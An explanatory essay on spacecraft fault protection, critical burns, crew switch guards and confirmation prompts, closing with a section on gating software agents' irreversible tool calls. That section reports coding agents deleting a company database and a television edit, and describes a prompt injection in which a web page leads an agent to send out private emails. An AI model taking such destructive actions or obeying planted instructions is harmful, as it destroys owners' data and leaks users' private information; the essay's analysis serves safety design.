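In 1998, operators recovered the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) by sending commands for weeks without receiving any telemetry. SOHO, a joint mission of ESA and NASA, studies the Sun at a distance of about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Operators lost contact with it on 25 June, and the joint investigation board attributed the loss to errors on the ground and found no fault in the spacecraft (NASA/ESA, 1998).

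SOHO's safe mode ran on hardwired analogue electronics, outside the control of the attitude computer, but it had a hidden dependence on software. It needed a gyroscope that operators had stopped to save wear, and onboard software had to restart it. A revised command sequence had left out the command that enabled the software to do so. Operators then misread the data and switched off a second gyroscope, which was correctly detecting that the spacecraft was rotating. According to NASA/ESA, SOHO spun faster until it lost control of its orientation, and then lost power.

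Vandenbussche reports in *SOHO's Recovery* that controllers kept transmitting commands for at least 12 hours a day. On 23 July, radar located the spacecraft, which was turning about once a minute. On 3 August, ground stations detected bursts of its radio signal lasting 2 to 10 seconds. ESA explained that the solar panels fell into shadow during each rotation, so the power supply kept rising and falling.

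Having two receivers on different antennas proved important. A sequence of commands reached the receiver whose antenna faced Earth, while attempts over the following days to use the opposite antenna failed.

The team needed to charge a battery before it could run the telemetry, but below 20 volts there was too little power to keep the battery's charge regulator on. Controllers therefore repeatedly sent the command to switch it on. On 8 August, after 10 hours of commanding, or nearly 700 rotations, they switched on the telemetry and received seven frames of data. They switched it off after a minute to save power, according to ESA. Vandenbussche reports that the minimum equipment for telemetry used 105 watts, while the batteries could gain charge over several rotations only if total consumption stayed below 67 watts.

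Vandenbussche doesn't say whether the regulator commands bypassed the flight software, but they probably did. The panels supplied enough power to charge the batteries for only about 45% of each rotation, or roughly 24 seconds. If the computer lost power for the rest of each rotation, it would have had to restart and process a command within those 24 seconds. A fast-starting computer might have managed that, so the recovery is stronger evidence for using simple commands that operators can safely repeat than for decoding commands in hardware.

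Once telemetry was back, the team also used the flight software, changing it so that heaters ran only when the solar panels could power them. The team spent 275 hours thawing the main propellant tank. SOHO returned to normal operation on 25 September.

Three days earlier, a more complicated command had set back the recovery. Controllers tried to change the rotation rate at which SOHO would enter safe mode, but a ground computer shifted the new limit by eight bits, which divided it by 256 and left it close to zero (NASA, 1998). The spacecraft accepted the value and immediately went back into safe mode. A command that only switches on a regulator contains no number for a ground computer to corrupt in this way.

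## When should a spacecraft not be allowed to stop what it has begun?

SOHO's return to safe mode did no lasting harm, because a spacecraft orbiting the Sun can usually wait while operators find the fault. Safe mode is designed to give them that time. As Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, it typically ends the running command sequence, switches off nonessential equipment and turns the spacecraft to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe.

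A spacecraft cannot safely pause some events partway through. A spacecraft approaching a planet too fast for gravity to capture it will fly past unless its engine slows it down. A lander cannot pause its descent for hours while operators study a fault. If a separation stops after two of four bolts have fired, the other two may hold the vehicles together at an angle, so that they can neither separate nor operate as one vehicle.

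*Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) defines a critical event as one that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals. The event is "hard" if failure has irreversible consequences and "soft" if the mission may still recover. Entering orbit around a distant planet is usually hard, while a small course correction is usually soft.

Safe mode can also interfere with an action before it starts. NASA describes a rehearsal in which Cassini's operators had to deal with a simulated entry into safe mode shortly before an important burn. The main engine's dust cover was still closed, so they had to open it before the engine could fire. After a real entry into safe mode, they carried out an 83-second burn before fully reconfiguring the spacecraft, according to The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation*.

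### Putting the event first

JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the laboratory's design practice, normally requires fault protection to put the spacecraft in a safe state that it can maintain for about two weeks. During a critical event, however, fault protection must put completing the event on time ahead of the spacecraft's safety.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a monitor can stop a burn, and let

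- *f* be the chance of a false alarm during the burn,
- *r* be the chance of a real fault that the monitor would detect,
- *s* be the chance that stopping loses the mission, and
- *c* be the chance that continuing through a real fault loses it.

Suppose a monitor stops a burn when it detects a fault. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm, *r* the chance of a real fault, *s* the chance that stopping loses the mission, and *c* the chance that continuing through a real fault loses it. The chance of losing the mission is (*f* + *r*) × *s* with the monitor on and *r* × *c* with it off. In an invented example where *f* is 0.5%, *r* is 0.1% and *c* is 100%, the monitor reduces the risk only if *s* is below about one in six. If stopping always loses the mission, the monitor raises the chance of loss from 0.1% to 0.6%. Whatever the values of *f*, *r* and *c*, the monitor cannot reduce the risk if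 stopping is certain to lose the mission.

Engineers therefore constrain fault protection during the event instead of switching it all off. Morgan divides faults into those that interfere with the running sequence and those that don't. A fault is non-interfering if neither it nor its response compromises the sequence, and the sequence doesn't compromise the response. The spacecraft can then deal with the fault while the sequence continues, for example by replacing a failed heater during a burn.

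Responses to faults that threaten the event itself have to stay on. Morgan gives the example of a Cassini valve that fails to close after letting high-pressure gas into the propellant tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning reached Earth, so only the spacecraft could act in time.

Designers can also make a drastic response harder to trigger by widening a limit or lengthening the time a reading must stay outside it. For responses such as cancelling a critical sequence, JPL requires two simultaneous, independent detections if one faulty sensor could otherwise cause a false alarm. An unwanted response then requires both detectors to fail, as with two switches in series.

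Some protective responses are triggered by a timer instead of a detected fault. If Cassini received no commands for a set period, usually several days, its software treated the radio as failed. The spacecraft then entered safe mode, pointed its main antenna at the Sun and later began switching to backup radio equipment. If the timer ran out during a burn, this response could ruin a manoeuvre that was going well, so operators need to reset such a timer beforehand.

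### Resuming after an interruption

Even with these precautions, a computer may restart or an engine may shut down halfway through. On JPL's spacecraft, a fault response never restarts an ordinary sequence that it has cancelled. According to Morgan, however, a critical-event sequence waits until the fault response has finished and then continues without instructions from Earth.

To resume a burn correctly, the computer needs a record of how much of it is complete, stored in memory that survives a restart. If a 60-minute burn stops after 40 minutes, a computer that restarts the sequence from the beginning will burn for 100 minutes in total, and one that keeps to the original end time will stop too early.

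Some preparations may also need repeating before a restart. Before its main engine fired, the asteroid probe NEAR used small thrusters for about 200 seconds to push the liquid oxidiser towards the outlets of its tanks. If the engine stopped and the liquid drifted away, restarting without this step could draw gas into the engine.

Backup equipment is useful only if it can take over fast enough. NEAR's backup attitude control unit took 7 to 9 seconds to start, during which no processor controlled the thrusters or reaction wheels. NEAR's thrusters normally needed 30 minutes of warming before firing, twice the planned length of its main burn at the asteroid. Designers can avoid such gaps by warming spare thrusters in advance and keeping a backup computer running with its own copy of the sequence. JPL at least requires that a backup unit be able to turn on and take full control without a command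 from the ground.

### Who changes the settings, and who restores them

Engineers and operators have to make these choices in advance, while they still have time to test them. In *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, Hogan (2009) advises makers of uncrewed Earth satellites to decide early how far onboard software may overrule ground commands, and to have the fault management engineers and flight operators negotiate this.

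Where applicable, JPL gives each fault response two switches. The stored sequence operates one, and the ground or other fault-protection software operates the other. A sequence can therefore turn off a response just before a burn and turn it back on afterwards, even if the spacecraft is out of contact.

A fault response left off by mistake leaves the spacecraft unprotected against the next fault. JPL therefore aims to keep responses on for the whole mission where possible. It also requires telemetry to show which responses are on and what each monitor detects, even when that monitor's response is off.

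The sequence must restore the normal settings however the event ends. If the last command in a successful burn restores them, an aborted burn never reaches that command, so the abort script needs its own copy.

### Three burns

Three spacecraft show what can happen when a burn has to be completed on time.

| | Cassini | NEAR | Akatsuki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Saturn | Asteroid Eros | Venus |
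| Date | 1 July 2004 (UTC) | 20 December 1998 | 7 December 2010 (Japan time) |
| Planned main burn | 96 minutes | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| What happened | Burn completed | Stopped in under a second | Stopped after about 158 seconds |
| Next chance if the burn failed | None | The next day, if the spacecraft was healthy | Years later |

### Cassini had to finish

Cassini weighed 12,600 pounds (5,700 kilograms), but its main engine produced only about 100 pounds of thrust (445 newtons), according to Spaceflight Now. It needed a long burn to slow down by 626 metres per second. A failed burn would have meant "a billion dollar fly by", as a team member put it in PBS's *Triumph at Saturn Part II*, because Cassini would have flown past Saturn.

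Controllers on Earth could not have intervened in time if Cassini's engine had failed at ignition for its Saturn orbit insertion burn. The *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline*, which lists the planned events, shows that signals took 84 minutes to reach Earth. A command sent as soon as news of the failure arrived would have reached Cassini 168 minutes after ignition, 72 minutes after the burn should have ended.

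The designers made the burn easier to complete by simplifying its goal. Gray and Brown (1998), in *Fault-tolerant guidance algorithms for Cassini's Saturn orbit insertion burn*, explain that the task came down to correcting the spacecraft's energy. For each kilogram of spacecraft, that energy is

*E* = *v*²/2 − *GM*/*r*

Here *v* is the spacecraft's speed, *r* is its distance from Saturn's centre, *M* is Saturn's mass and *G* is the gravitational constant. If *E* is positive, the spacecraft escapes, and if it is negative, Saturn has captured it. Cassini therefore didn't have to follow an exact pattern of thrust, as long as the engine removed enough energy in time. Gray and Brown describe onboard software that could diagnose combinations of problems, then restart and complete the burn.

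A delay would still have made braking less effective. Slowing by a small amount Δ*v* removes about *v* × Δ*v* of energy per unit mass, so braking removes the most energy where the spacecraft is moving fastest. At its closest approach, 80,230 kilometres from Saturn's centre, Cassini was travelling at about 31 kilometres per second. At twice that distance its speed was about 22 kilometres per second, so the same braking would have removed nearly 30% less energy.

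Operators activated the planned sequence eight days before the burn and kept other activity to a minimum. The sequence began issuing commands 29 hours before ignition. Both data recorders stored engineering data, so the loss of one would not have erased the evidence of a failure.

Cassini also had to turn off its telemetry and send only a plain radio signal. In 2001, four years after launch, the project was newly required to stay in contact during the burn. Webster (2007), in *Multiple Orbits, Multiple Targets, Living with Risk Every Day*, explains that pointing the main antenna at Earth would have meant thrusting in a less efficient direction, which would have required up to 87 metres per second of extra velocity change. The team instead persuaded managers to accept a weaker antenna, whose signal was only 10 decibels above the background noise, or ten times as strong. Changes in the signal's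 frequency would still show whether the spacecraft was slowing down.

Cassini's burn to enter orbit around Saturn succeeded. Saturn's gravity was due to capture the spacecraft 78 minutes after ignition. If the engine had failed permanently after 60 minutes, Cassini would have escaped, but after 80 minutes it would have stayed in a very elongated orbit. The designers had known for years that, until capture, continuing the burn was safer than stopping it.

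Cassini's burn to enter orbit around Saturn could not safely continue indefinitely, however. According to Energy Daily's *Cassini Sails Flawlessly Into Saturn's Orbit* (2004), the spacecraft would have used up all its propellant if the burn had not ended as it did. The timeline let the burn run up to 10 minutes late, which left room for weak thrust or an interruption. The critical sequence would end no later than 114 minutes after ignition, and an ordinary sequence would follow.

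### NEAR stopped for no good reason

A missed burn did not have to end NEAR's mission, because the spacecraft could catch up with Eros later. Operators had already loaded a spare burn for the next day. Stopping the burn at a sign of trouble was therefore reasonable, but the limit used to detect trouble was wrong.

*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reports that the software checked for sideways thrust by averaging four accelerometer readings taken over about 40 milliseconds, and stopped the burn if the average exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared. The normal jolt of ignition probably exceeded 0.15. The engine had produced a similar jolt in July 1997, its only earlier firing, but the team had not recognised its importance. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the jolt, or at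 least filtered their readings more heavily or used a higher limit.

The abort then caused much more damage than the lost burn. During the burn, small thrusters controlled NEAR's attitude, and the abort script lacked the command that should have returned control to the reaction wheels. The thrusters started turning the spacecraft towards its safe attitude at about 1 degree per second. The script then cut their power, 24 seconds after the abort. The wheels could not stop the rotation in time, and the solar panels swung past the Sun.

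Controllers lost NEAR's radio signal 37 seconds after the abort. Signals took 20 minutes and 42 seconds each way, so even an immediate response would have arrived more than 41 minutes after the engine stopped. By then, the spacecraft had begun firing its thrusters to remove excess momentum.

A safeguard on these firings made matters worse. If a firing lasted more than 300 seconds, the software switched to the other attitude control unit. To prevent endless switching, it stopped doing this after five switches, which also removed the time limit on the thrusters. NEAR fired them in 15 episodes lasting about 7,910 seconds in total, and some of the later ones were very long. It lost 29 kilograms of fuel, probably most of it after the time limit was removed. Low power also shut down the data recorders and erased their contents. Despite 128 simulations, Hoffman and colleagues could not fully explain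 why the spacecraft took so long to recover.

Continuing the burn would have been safer for NEAR, because its engine was healthy. But with a correct abort script, stopping would probably have been harmless. Hoffman and colleagues think the spacecraft could then probably have recovered in time for a backup burn. The team had not simulated an abort beforehand, and every abort simulation they ran later showed the effect of the command missing from the script.

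NEAR was silent for 27 hours. On 3 January 1999 it made up for the lost burn, and it reached Eros 13 months late with about a third as much fuel left as it would otherwise have had. It still orbited the asteroid for a year, according to Santo (2002) in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*.

Hoffman and colleagues warn that a wrong limit can do as much damage as a software error, so limits need the same review and testing as software. The engineer who understood the whole spacecraft had not taken part in the last review of the burn commands. They recommend that this engineer approve all critical scripts and that a formal board control changes to the onboard rules.

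The team also changed some limits for later burns. For example, it lowered the momentum at which the thrusters would fire without the 30-minute warm-up from 6 to 4 newton-metre-seconds, and restored the old value after each burn. It chose the lower limit because a quick correction after an abort was safer than a long wait.

### Akatsuki's engine was failing

Akatsuki, a Venus probe built by the Japanese space agency JAXA, had a real fault. A valve in the line that pressurised its fuel tank did not open properly, so the fuel pressure fell during the burn. JAXA concluded that fuel and oxidiser vapours had met at the valve and formed salt, which blocked it. With too little fuel, the engine burned too hot, and its nozzle probably broke.

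About 152 seconds after ignition, Akatsuki's thrust dropped and the spacecraft began to turn. The onboard software stopped the engine a few seconds later. The spacecraft had completed only about 22% of the planned burn, so it flew past Venus and went into orbit around the Sun.

Akatsuki lost its chance to enter orbit that day when it stopped the burn, but it would probably have lost that chance even if it had continued. The spacecraft was turning, and its damaged engine could not reliably slow it down and might have harmed the rest of the vehicle. The small thrusters together had only about a fifth of the main engine's thrust, so they would have needed at least 45 minutes to finish the burn. By then Akatsuki would have been far past the best place to brake.

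The stop preserved Akatsuki for another attempt. On 7 December 2015, it fired four of its small thrusters for about 20 minutes and entered a much larger orbit around Venus than JAXA had originally planned.

Engineers had reason to worry about such valves before Akatsuki flew. Hayden and Tumer attribute the loss of NASA's Mars Observer in 1993 to oxidiser that leaked through similar valves and reacted with fuel in the pipes. But Akatsuki had a blockage, and knowing about the earlier leak would not necessarily have revealed it. A fuel-pressure check before ignition might also have missed it, since the pressure fell only once the engine was burning fuel.

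### When finishing destroys the spacecraft

Past a certain point, interrupting an action can do more harm than completing it. That point does not always come with the execute command. Cassini passed it before ignition, because it would have flown past Saturn without the burn. Once Saturn had captured it, the spacecraft could again survive stopping the burn. For a landing, the point may come when the lander enters the atmosphere. The engines must still stop at touchdown, but Mars Polar Lander's software probably shut them down too early.

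The loss of CONTOUR, a NASA comet probe, shows the limits of this rule. The probe fired a solid rocket motor in August 2002 to leave Earth orbit, and controllers never regained contact. NASA's *Contour Mishap Investigation* records that the mission had not provided for telemetry during the burn. Observers later saw what appeared to be three objects near the probe's expected position.

Hayden and Tumer list the cause as overheating by the motor's exhaust, which was hot enough to melt some components. The motor's nozzle sat unusually deep inside the spacecraft. If that explanation is right, completing the burn destroyed the vehicle, and stopping early might have saved it. In the earlier formula, *c* was close to 1, but *s* might have been much smaller, because a spacecraft still in Earth orbit could perhaps have served some purpose.

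Nobody can switch off an ordinary solid motor once it is burning. Temperature sensors on CONTOUR could have recorded the danger but not prevented it. Hayden and Tumer suggest that the spacecraft might have slowed its burn if it had used an engine whose thrust could be reduced. With a solid motor, the last chance to prevent a dangerous burn is before ignition, so designers have to show by analysis and testing that the spacecraft can survive a full burn.

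A liquid-fuelled engine can be shut down during a burn, so a sensible rule would compare the outcomes of stopping and continuing at each stage. A small loss of thrust during Cassini's burn to enter orbit around Saturn would have justified burning for longer. But if a fire had been about to reach the tanks, it would have been better to stop, even if that meant failing to enter orbit, because an intact spacecraft could at least have sent back pictures as it flew past.

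The point of no return can also depend on how long the equipment can withstand an unfinished action. When a Space Shuttle docked with the International Space Station, the station had to stop controlling its attitude so that the two vehicles would not strain the docking mechanism. Under the flight rules that Hayden and Tumer reproduce, the operators tried a backup source for the command if the station was still controlling its attitude 20 seconds after capture. If it was still doing so after 65 seconds, the Shuttle's crew opened the latches and abandoned the attempt before the forces could exceed the mechanism's limits.

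## How do crews guard against throwing the wrong switch?

On a crewed spacecraft, an astronaut can start an irreversible action by hand, without a radio link or a ground team in between. The astronaut might move a control by accident, such as by brushing it with a sleeve (a slip), or move it deliberately but choose the wrong control or the wrong moment (a mistake). Most physical guards work well against slips but poorly against mistakes.

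| Device | How it works | Slip it prevents | Error that gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinged cover | The crew lift the cover to reach the switch | A sleeve or a floating object catches the switch | Somebody lifts the wrong cover |
| Lever lock | The handle moves only after the crew pull it outward | A knock pushes the handle sideways | Somebody moves it deliberately at the wrong time |
| Recessed button | The button sits below the panel's surface | A palm or elbow presses on the panel | A fingertip presses the wrong button |
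| Circuit breaker left open | No power reaches the switches beyond it | Somebody bumps one of those switches | A knock closes the breaker itself |
| Separate arm and fire switches | The action needs both, and they sit apart | One accidental movement | Somebody carries out both steps of the wrong action |

Layout and labelling help crews avoid picking the wrong control. NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces*, a set of requirements for displays and controls, calls for minimum distances between controls, or guards where there is too little room. Controls for hazardous or irreversible actions must have distinctive coding, such as a colour. If the crew operate controls without looking, they must be able to tell them apart by position or touch, even through a pressurised glove.

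NASA recommends push buttons for momentary actions, but not for functions whose state must be visible from the control's position. A toggle therefore suits arming, because the crew can see which way it points, and a button suits firing. But a toggle shows only what someone selected, which may differ from the circuit's actual state.

NASA's *JSC Design and Procedural Standards* (2015), a collection of rules from the Johnson Space Center, requires separate displays and separate controls for arming and firing explosive devices. The manual switches must be physically separated and guarded. The crew must also be able to disarm a device promptly when they no longer need it.

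### Separating Apollo from its rocket

On the way to the Moon, Apollo's crew fired explosive charges to separate their spacecraft from the rocket's upper stage. The main steps were:

1. They closed the circuit breakers that fed the system controlling the explosive devices.
2. They turned on two logic switches. These powered the relays and timers that chose which charges to fire and when, but did not power the charges.
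3. Mission control checked the telemetry and gave permission to arm. The crew then turned on two arm switches, which connected separate batteries to the firing circuits.
4. They pressed a guarded button to separate.

Bumping the button before the third step could not fire the charges, because the firing circuits had no power. The crew could also turn everything off again any time before the fourth step.

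The order of the second and third steps protected against faulty electronics as well as crew mistakes. If a logic relay closed by mistake when it received power, mission control could see the fault while the firing circuits still had no power. Apollo's sequence would very probably have caught the kind of fault that caused the WIRE telescope to lose its cover.

The switches came in pairs because Apollo had two complete firing systems in parallel, so one dead battery or broken switch would not leave the spacecraft attached to its rocket.

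### Touchscreens and the controls that remain

Displays have replaced most switches in newer cockpits. The Space Shuttle had more than a thousand switches and other controls. Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, has three main displays and roughly 60 physical switches, along with hand controllers for manual flight. SpaceX's Crew Dragon relies mainly on three touchscreens. It also has a row of physical buttons below them for emergency responses and other important commands, and a handle that the crew pull and twist to start a launch escape.

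A display can hide commands that make no sense in the current phase of flight, and it can show a valve's pressure next to the command that opens it. But designers can't put a hinged cover over a single button on a touchscreen, so software has to provide the second step that a cover would add. NASA requires operator confirmation before any critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive command. If the same program draws the button and the confirmation, one software fault could affect both.

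NASA also requires an explicit command to change between simulation, test and operational modes. Without one, a crew member who thought the display was in simulation mode could send a real command.

Slow displays can also cause errors. NASA warns that people who see no response may enter a command again. It says a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, and one within a second is fast enough not to interrupt the user's train of thought.

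Emergency responses are the clearest case for physical controls. NASA requires that the crew be able to start them manually without relying on a display, because a crew may see a fire or a leak that the spacecraft has not detected. It gives a fixed button on a panel as an example. Such a button would also remain available if the displays failed.

Acceleration limits where designers can put these controls. NASA cites a study of experienced astronauts and aviators in pressure suits, whose forward reach fell by 6% at three times Earth's gravity, 18% at four times and 32% at five times. NASA therefore requires that any controls used above three times Earth's gravity be ones the crew can work with their hands and wrists, without reaching.

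An escape control has to be quick to use but hard to trigger by accident. A confirmation box would slow the crew down when they may have only seconds. Dragon's handle requires two movements with one grip, so a knock is unlikely to trigger it, and a crew member doesn't have to search for a second control.

### What NASA requires of the crew's controls

In the current edition of its standard for human-rated systems, NASA (2026) ranks the ways to deal with human error. Designers should prevent an error if they can. If they can't, they should make it less likely and let the crew detect and correct it. Limiting the damage is the last resort. For an explosive bolt, most of the effort has to go into prevention, because the crew can't undo the firing.

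The same standard requires every control to have protection against accidental activation, such as a guard, a cover, separation from other controls or the need for two actions. NASA also applies this rule to controls for failures and aborts, which designers might otherwise leave exposed so that the crew could reach them quickly.

NASA also limits how many errors the design of a display or control may cause. In tests of the real tasks, each user may get at most 5% of a task's steps wrong, and at most 10% of users may get any given step wrong. For errors that could lead to a catastrophe, the limit is zero. If such an error occurs, engineers must find its cause, correct it to NASA's satisfaction and repeat the test.

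A small test with no errors can't show that dangerous errors are rare. If users have a probability *p* of making a dangerous error on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 14%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 20 attempts. It takes about 300 error-free attempts to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. Few projects could run that many realistic attempts, so a successful test can't replace an interlock.

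The error limits also leave out bumping a control because of fatigue, which NASA does not count as an error caused by the design. A panel could therefore meet the limits even if tired people sometimes hit the wrong switch. The separate rule on accidental activation has to cover that risk.

Crews also need protection from automation that does the wrong thing. NASA requires that a human operator be able to override automated systems and shut them down safely. If a system prompts the crew to take control and nobody does, it must keep operating safely. Only a person may start an autonomous robotic system or restart it after an emergency stop.

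NASA exempts from these rules cases in which events move too fast for a person to intervene successfully. It also accepts that the crew must not be able to change some settings, because changing them would be unsafe. A spacecraft can therefore leave the crew in charge and still block a particular action at a particular moment. It is difficult to decide which blocks the crew should be able to override, since a sensor may be faulty or the crew may have misread the situation.

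### The broken breaker on Apollo 11

Apollo 11's lunar module had a circuit breaker that the crew left open until they needed to arm the engine for takeoff from the Moon. The crew pushed in the breaker's knob to close the circuit and pulled it out to open it, so the knob of an open breaker stuck out from the panel, where a passing object could hit it.

After their moonwalk in July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin found that the knob of the engine arm breaker had broken off and that two other breakers had closed. NASA wrote in its mission report that the most probable cause was that the oxygen purge system, an emergency oxygen supply on top of an astronaut's backpack, hit the breakers as the two men prepared to go outside. Simulations in a lunar module showed that this could happen.

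If that explanation is right, the backpack caused both kinds of failure. It accidentally closed two circuits and damaged the control for a third that the crew would need to get home.

Aldrin closed the breaker by pushing in what remained of it with a felt-tip pen. In a History.com article by Kennedy, NASA's chief historian, William Barry, says that the two astronauts would probably have been stuck if it had stayed open, though mission control and the crew would have worked hard to find another way to close the circuit. NASA's report, by contrast, concludes that the mission's hardware problems did not compromise safety. The outcome was safe, but the crew depended on a damaged part and an improvised tool. With the knob gone, they also could not open the breaker again by hand.

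NASA decided to fit guards over the breakers from Apollo 12 onward. A guard is a good solution because it keeps a backpack from hitting the breakers without adding an electrical part that could fail when the crew needs the engine. Designers have to leave room for a gloved finger, or the guard could prevent the crew from closing a breaker.

### SpaceShipTwo unlocked too early

A cover would not have prevented the loss of SpaceShipTwo, because the copilot meant to move the lever. Scaled Composites was developing this rocket plane to carry Virgin Galactic's passengers to the edge of space. A "feather" system rotated the vehicle's twin tailbooms upward by 60 degrees to slow and steady it on its return. Actuators raised and lowered the tailbooms, and locks held them down when the crew did not need the system.

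Raising the tail was supposed to take two steps. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the copilot first pulled a lever to release the locks, and then both pilots had to pull two more levers to start the motor that moved the tail.

*In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, describes the flight of 31 October 2014. The copilot was supposed to unlock the tail at 1.4 times the speed of sound, while the rocket motor was firing. Unlocking during the climb reduced the risk that a jammed lock would leave the tail down for re-entry. But the copilot unlocked the tail just after the vehicle passed 0.8 times the speed of sound.

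Scaled had not designed the actuators to hold the tail down between about 0.9 and 1.1 times the speed of sound, where aerodynamic and inertial forces on the tail were stronger than the actuators could resist. The tail rose without a command, and the vehicle broke apart about 13 seconds after its release from the carrier aircraft. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

The two-step procedure failed because the second step controlled the motor, but the force of the air raised the tail. Near the speed of sound, SpaceShipTwo's locks were the only inhibit strong enough to hold the tail down, and the first step released them. Range safety rules for explosive circuits guard against a similar error by counting only switches in the path of the firing current as inhibits.

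The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error that could cause a catastrophe. It said that time pressure, along with vibration and loads the copilot had not recently experienced, contributed to his error. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015) quotes investigator Catherine Wilson as saying that Scaled had not considered that a pilot might unlock the feather before the craft reached 1.4 times the speed of sound. The company therefore built in no safeguards against it.

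People at Scaled understood that early unlocking could be catastrophic, according to Smithsonian Magazine, but the vehicle had no system to warn the pilots against it. SpaceRef reports that investigators found only one documented discussion with the two pilots about the forces on the tail near the speed of sound, and it took place more than three years before the accident. The company evidently relied on the pilots to know the danger and time the unlocking correctly.

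The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) missed a chance to correct this. Federal rules required the hazard analysis to consider human errors, and Scaled's did not meet that requirement. The FAA noticed the shortcomings only after it had issued the permit for the test flights and renewed it once, and it then granted a waiver.

A mechanical block on the unlocking lever, released by a speed sensor, could have prevented the copilot's error. But if the sensor had failed and left the block in place, the crew might have had to re-enter with the tail down, which was also dangerous. The block would therefore have needed either backup sensors or an override requiring a separate, deliberate action. Actuators strong enough to hold the tail at every speed would have avoided this problem, but they would probably have been heavier.

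### When people stop reading the prompt

NASA describes its Johnson Space Center rules as based on lessons learned and best practices. Apollo 11's breaker guards are a typical example. Engineers found a cause, reproduced it and blocked it. This is good evidence that a guard can protect against a particular knock, but it doesn't show how much guards reduce errors overall.

NASA expects confirmation prompts to reduce the chance of accidental commands, but doesn't give a figure. Like the prompts on ground consoles, they should catch slips better than mistakes. A copilot who believed it was time to unlock SpaceShipTwo's tail would probably have answered yes to such a prompt.

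Prompts also lose their effect through habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. If one command in a thousand is wrong, the right answer to the other 999 prompts is yes. People soon learn to press the button before reading the question, and confirming becomes an automatic part of giving the command.

An invented example shows why this matters for deciding which commands need a prompt. Suppose a crew sends 40 commands a day, four of them hazardous, and one command in a thousand is wrong. Over 1,000 days, about four of the 4,000 hazardous commands would be wrong. Suppose also that the crew catches 90% of errors when prompts are rare, but only 20% when every command has one.

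| Commands with a prompt | Prompts per day | Wrong hazardous commands that get through in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 3.2 |
| Hazardous only | 4 | 0.4 |

In this example, prompting for every command lets through eight times as many dangerous errors. The real percentages would depend on the crew and the display, but adding prompts to harmless commands can easily make the dangerous ones less safe. The same concern applies to approval prompts for software agents.

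Designers can slow habituation by making confirmation require some thought. "Are you sure?" looks the same every time, while "Release the forward hatch? Pressure outside: zero" gives the crew a fact that might change their minds. Having them select the equipment's name from a list would also make it harder to confirm without thinking, but it takes longer and would be a poor choice for an emergency.

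A second person can catch a mistake that the first does not see, although studies of hospital staff double-checking each other's drug doses have had mixed results. The benefit depends on how independent the two people are. If each misses one error in ten, independently of the other, only 1% of errors get past both. But if half of the errors that the first person misses come from a procedure that misleads both of them, the figure rises to 5.5%. A colleague who only answers "ready" when asked "ready to fire?" may add almost no protection.

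Apollo's check before arming was stronger because mission control looked at telemetry from the logic circuits instead of asking the crew whether they had set the switches correctly. On SpaceShipTwo, both pilots had to act before the motor would raise the tail, but the copilot could release the locks alone. A second person's agreement would have been more useful for releasing the locks, though a busy pilot would have had only seconds to notice that the speed was wrong.

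## Can a software agent's actions be sorted by consequence in the same way?

A software agent is a program built on a language model. It acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "read file", "send email" or "issue refund". The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as an email's recipient and text. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next call. A call has no effect until the software runs it, so a gate placed just before that step can block a dangerous action.

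Some of these actions can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of a payment that has settled and unique data deleted without a backup. Agents have already made such deletions. A coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Another agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

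Irreversible tool calls appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, labeled each call in isolation, so the figure could miss calls that do harm only in combination. The share may also grow. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use over 16 months.

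### What spacecraft engineers know in advance

Spacecraft engineers can classify commands because the list is fixed. They know which hardware each command reaches, and they analyse the hazards before anyone sends a command. A few commands, such as "load memory" and "start schedule", don't fit a single category, but the engineers know which ones they are.

An agent's list of tools is often not fixed in advance. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, users routinely combine tools from several suppliers in one session, and usually nobody has analysed the hazards of that combination. The tools also act on systems that other people own and change, so deleting a customer record might start an automatic process that the agent's owner does not know about.

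The protocol lets suppliers label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside systems. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, which is a safer default than the "none" that Yamcs gives to unlabelled spacecraft commands. However, a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so under the protocol, software should not trust labels from unknown suppliers.

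Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. A tool that searches a user's email does no harm by itself. But if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can hide instructions on a page that lead the agent to find private emails and send them out. Commands in a stored spacecraft sequence can also be harmless individually and harmful together, but engineers can simulate the sequence before they load it. An agent usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so the full sequence isn't available to simulate beforehand.

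### What counts as reversible

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions can be undone exactly. The results of compensable actions can be made acceptable at a cost, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions have no remedy, or none at a tolerable cost.

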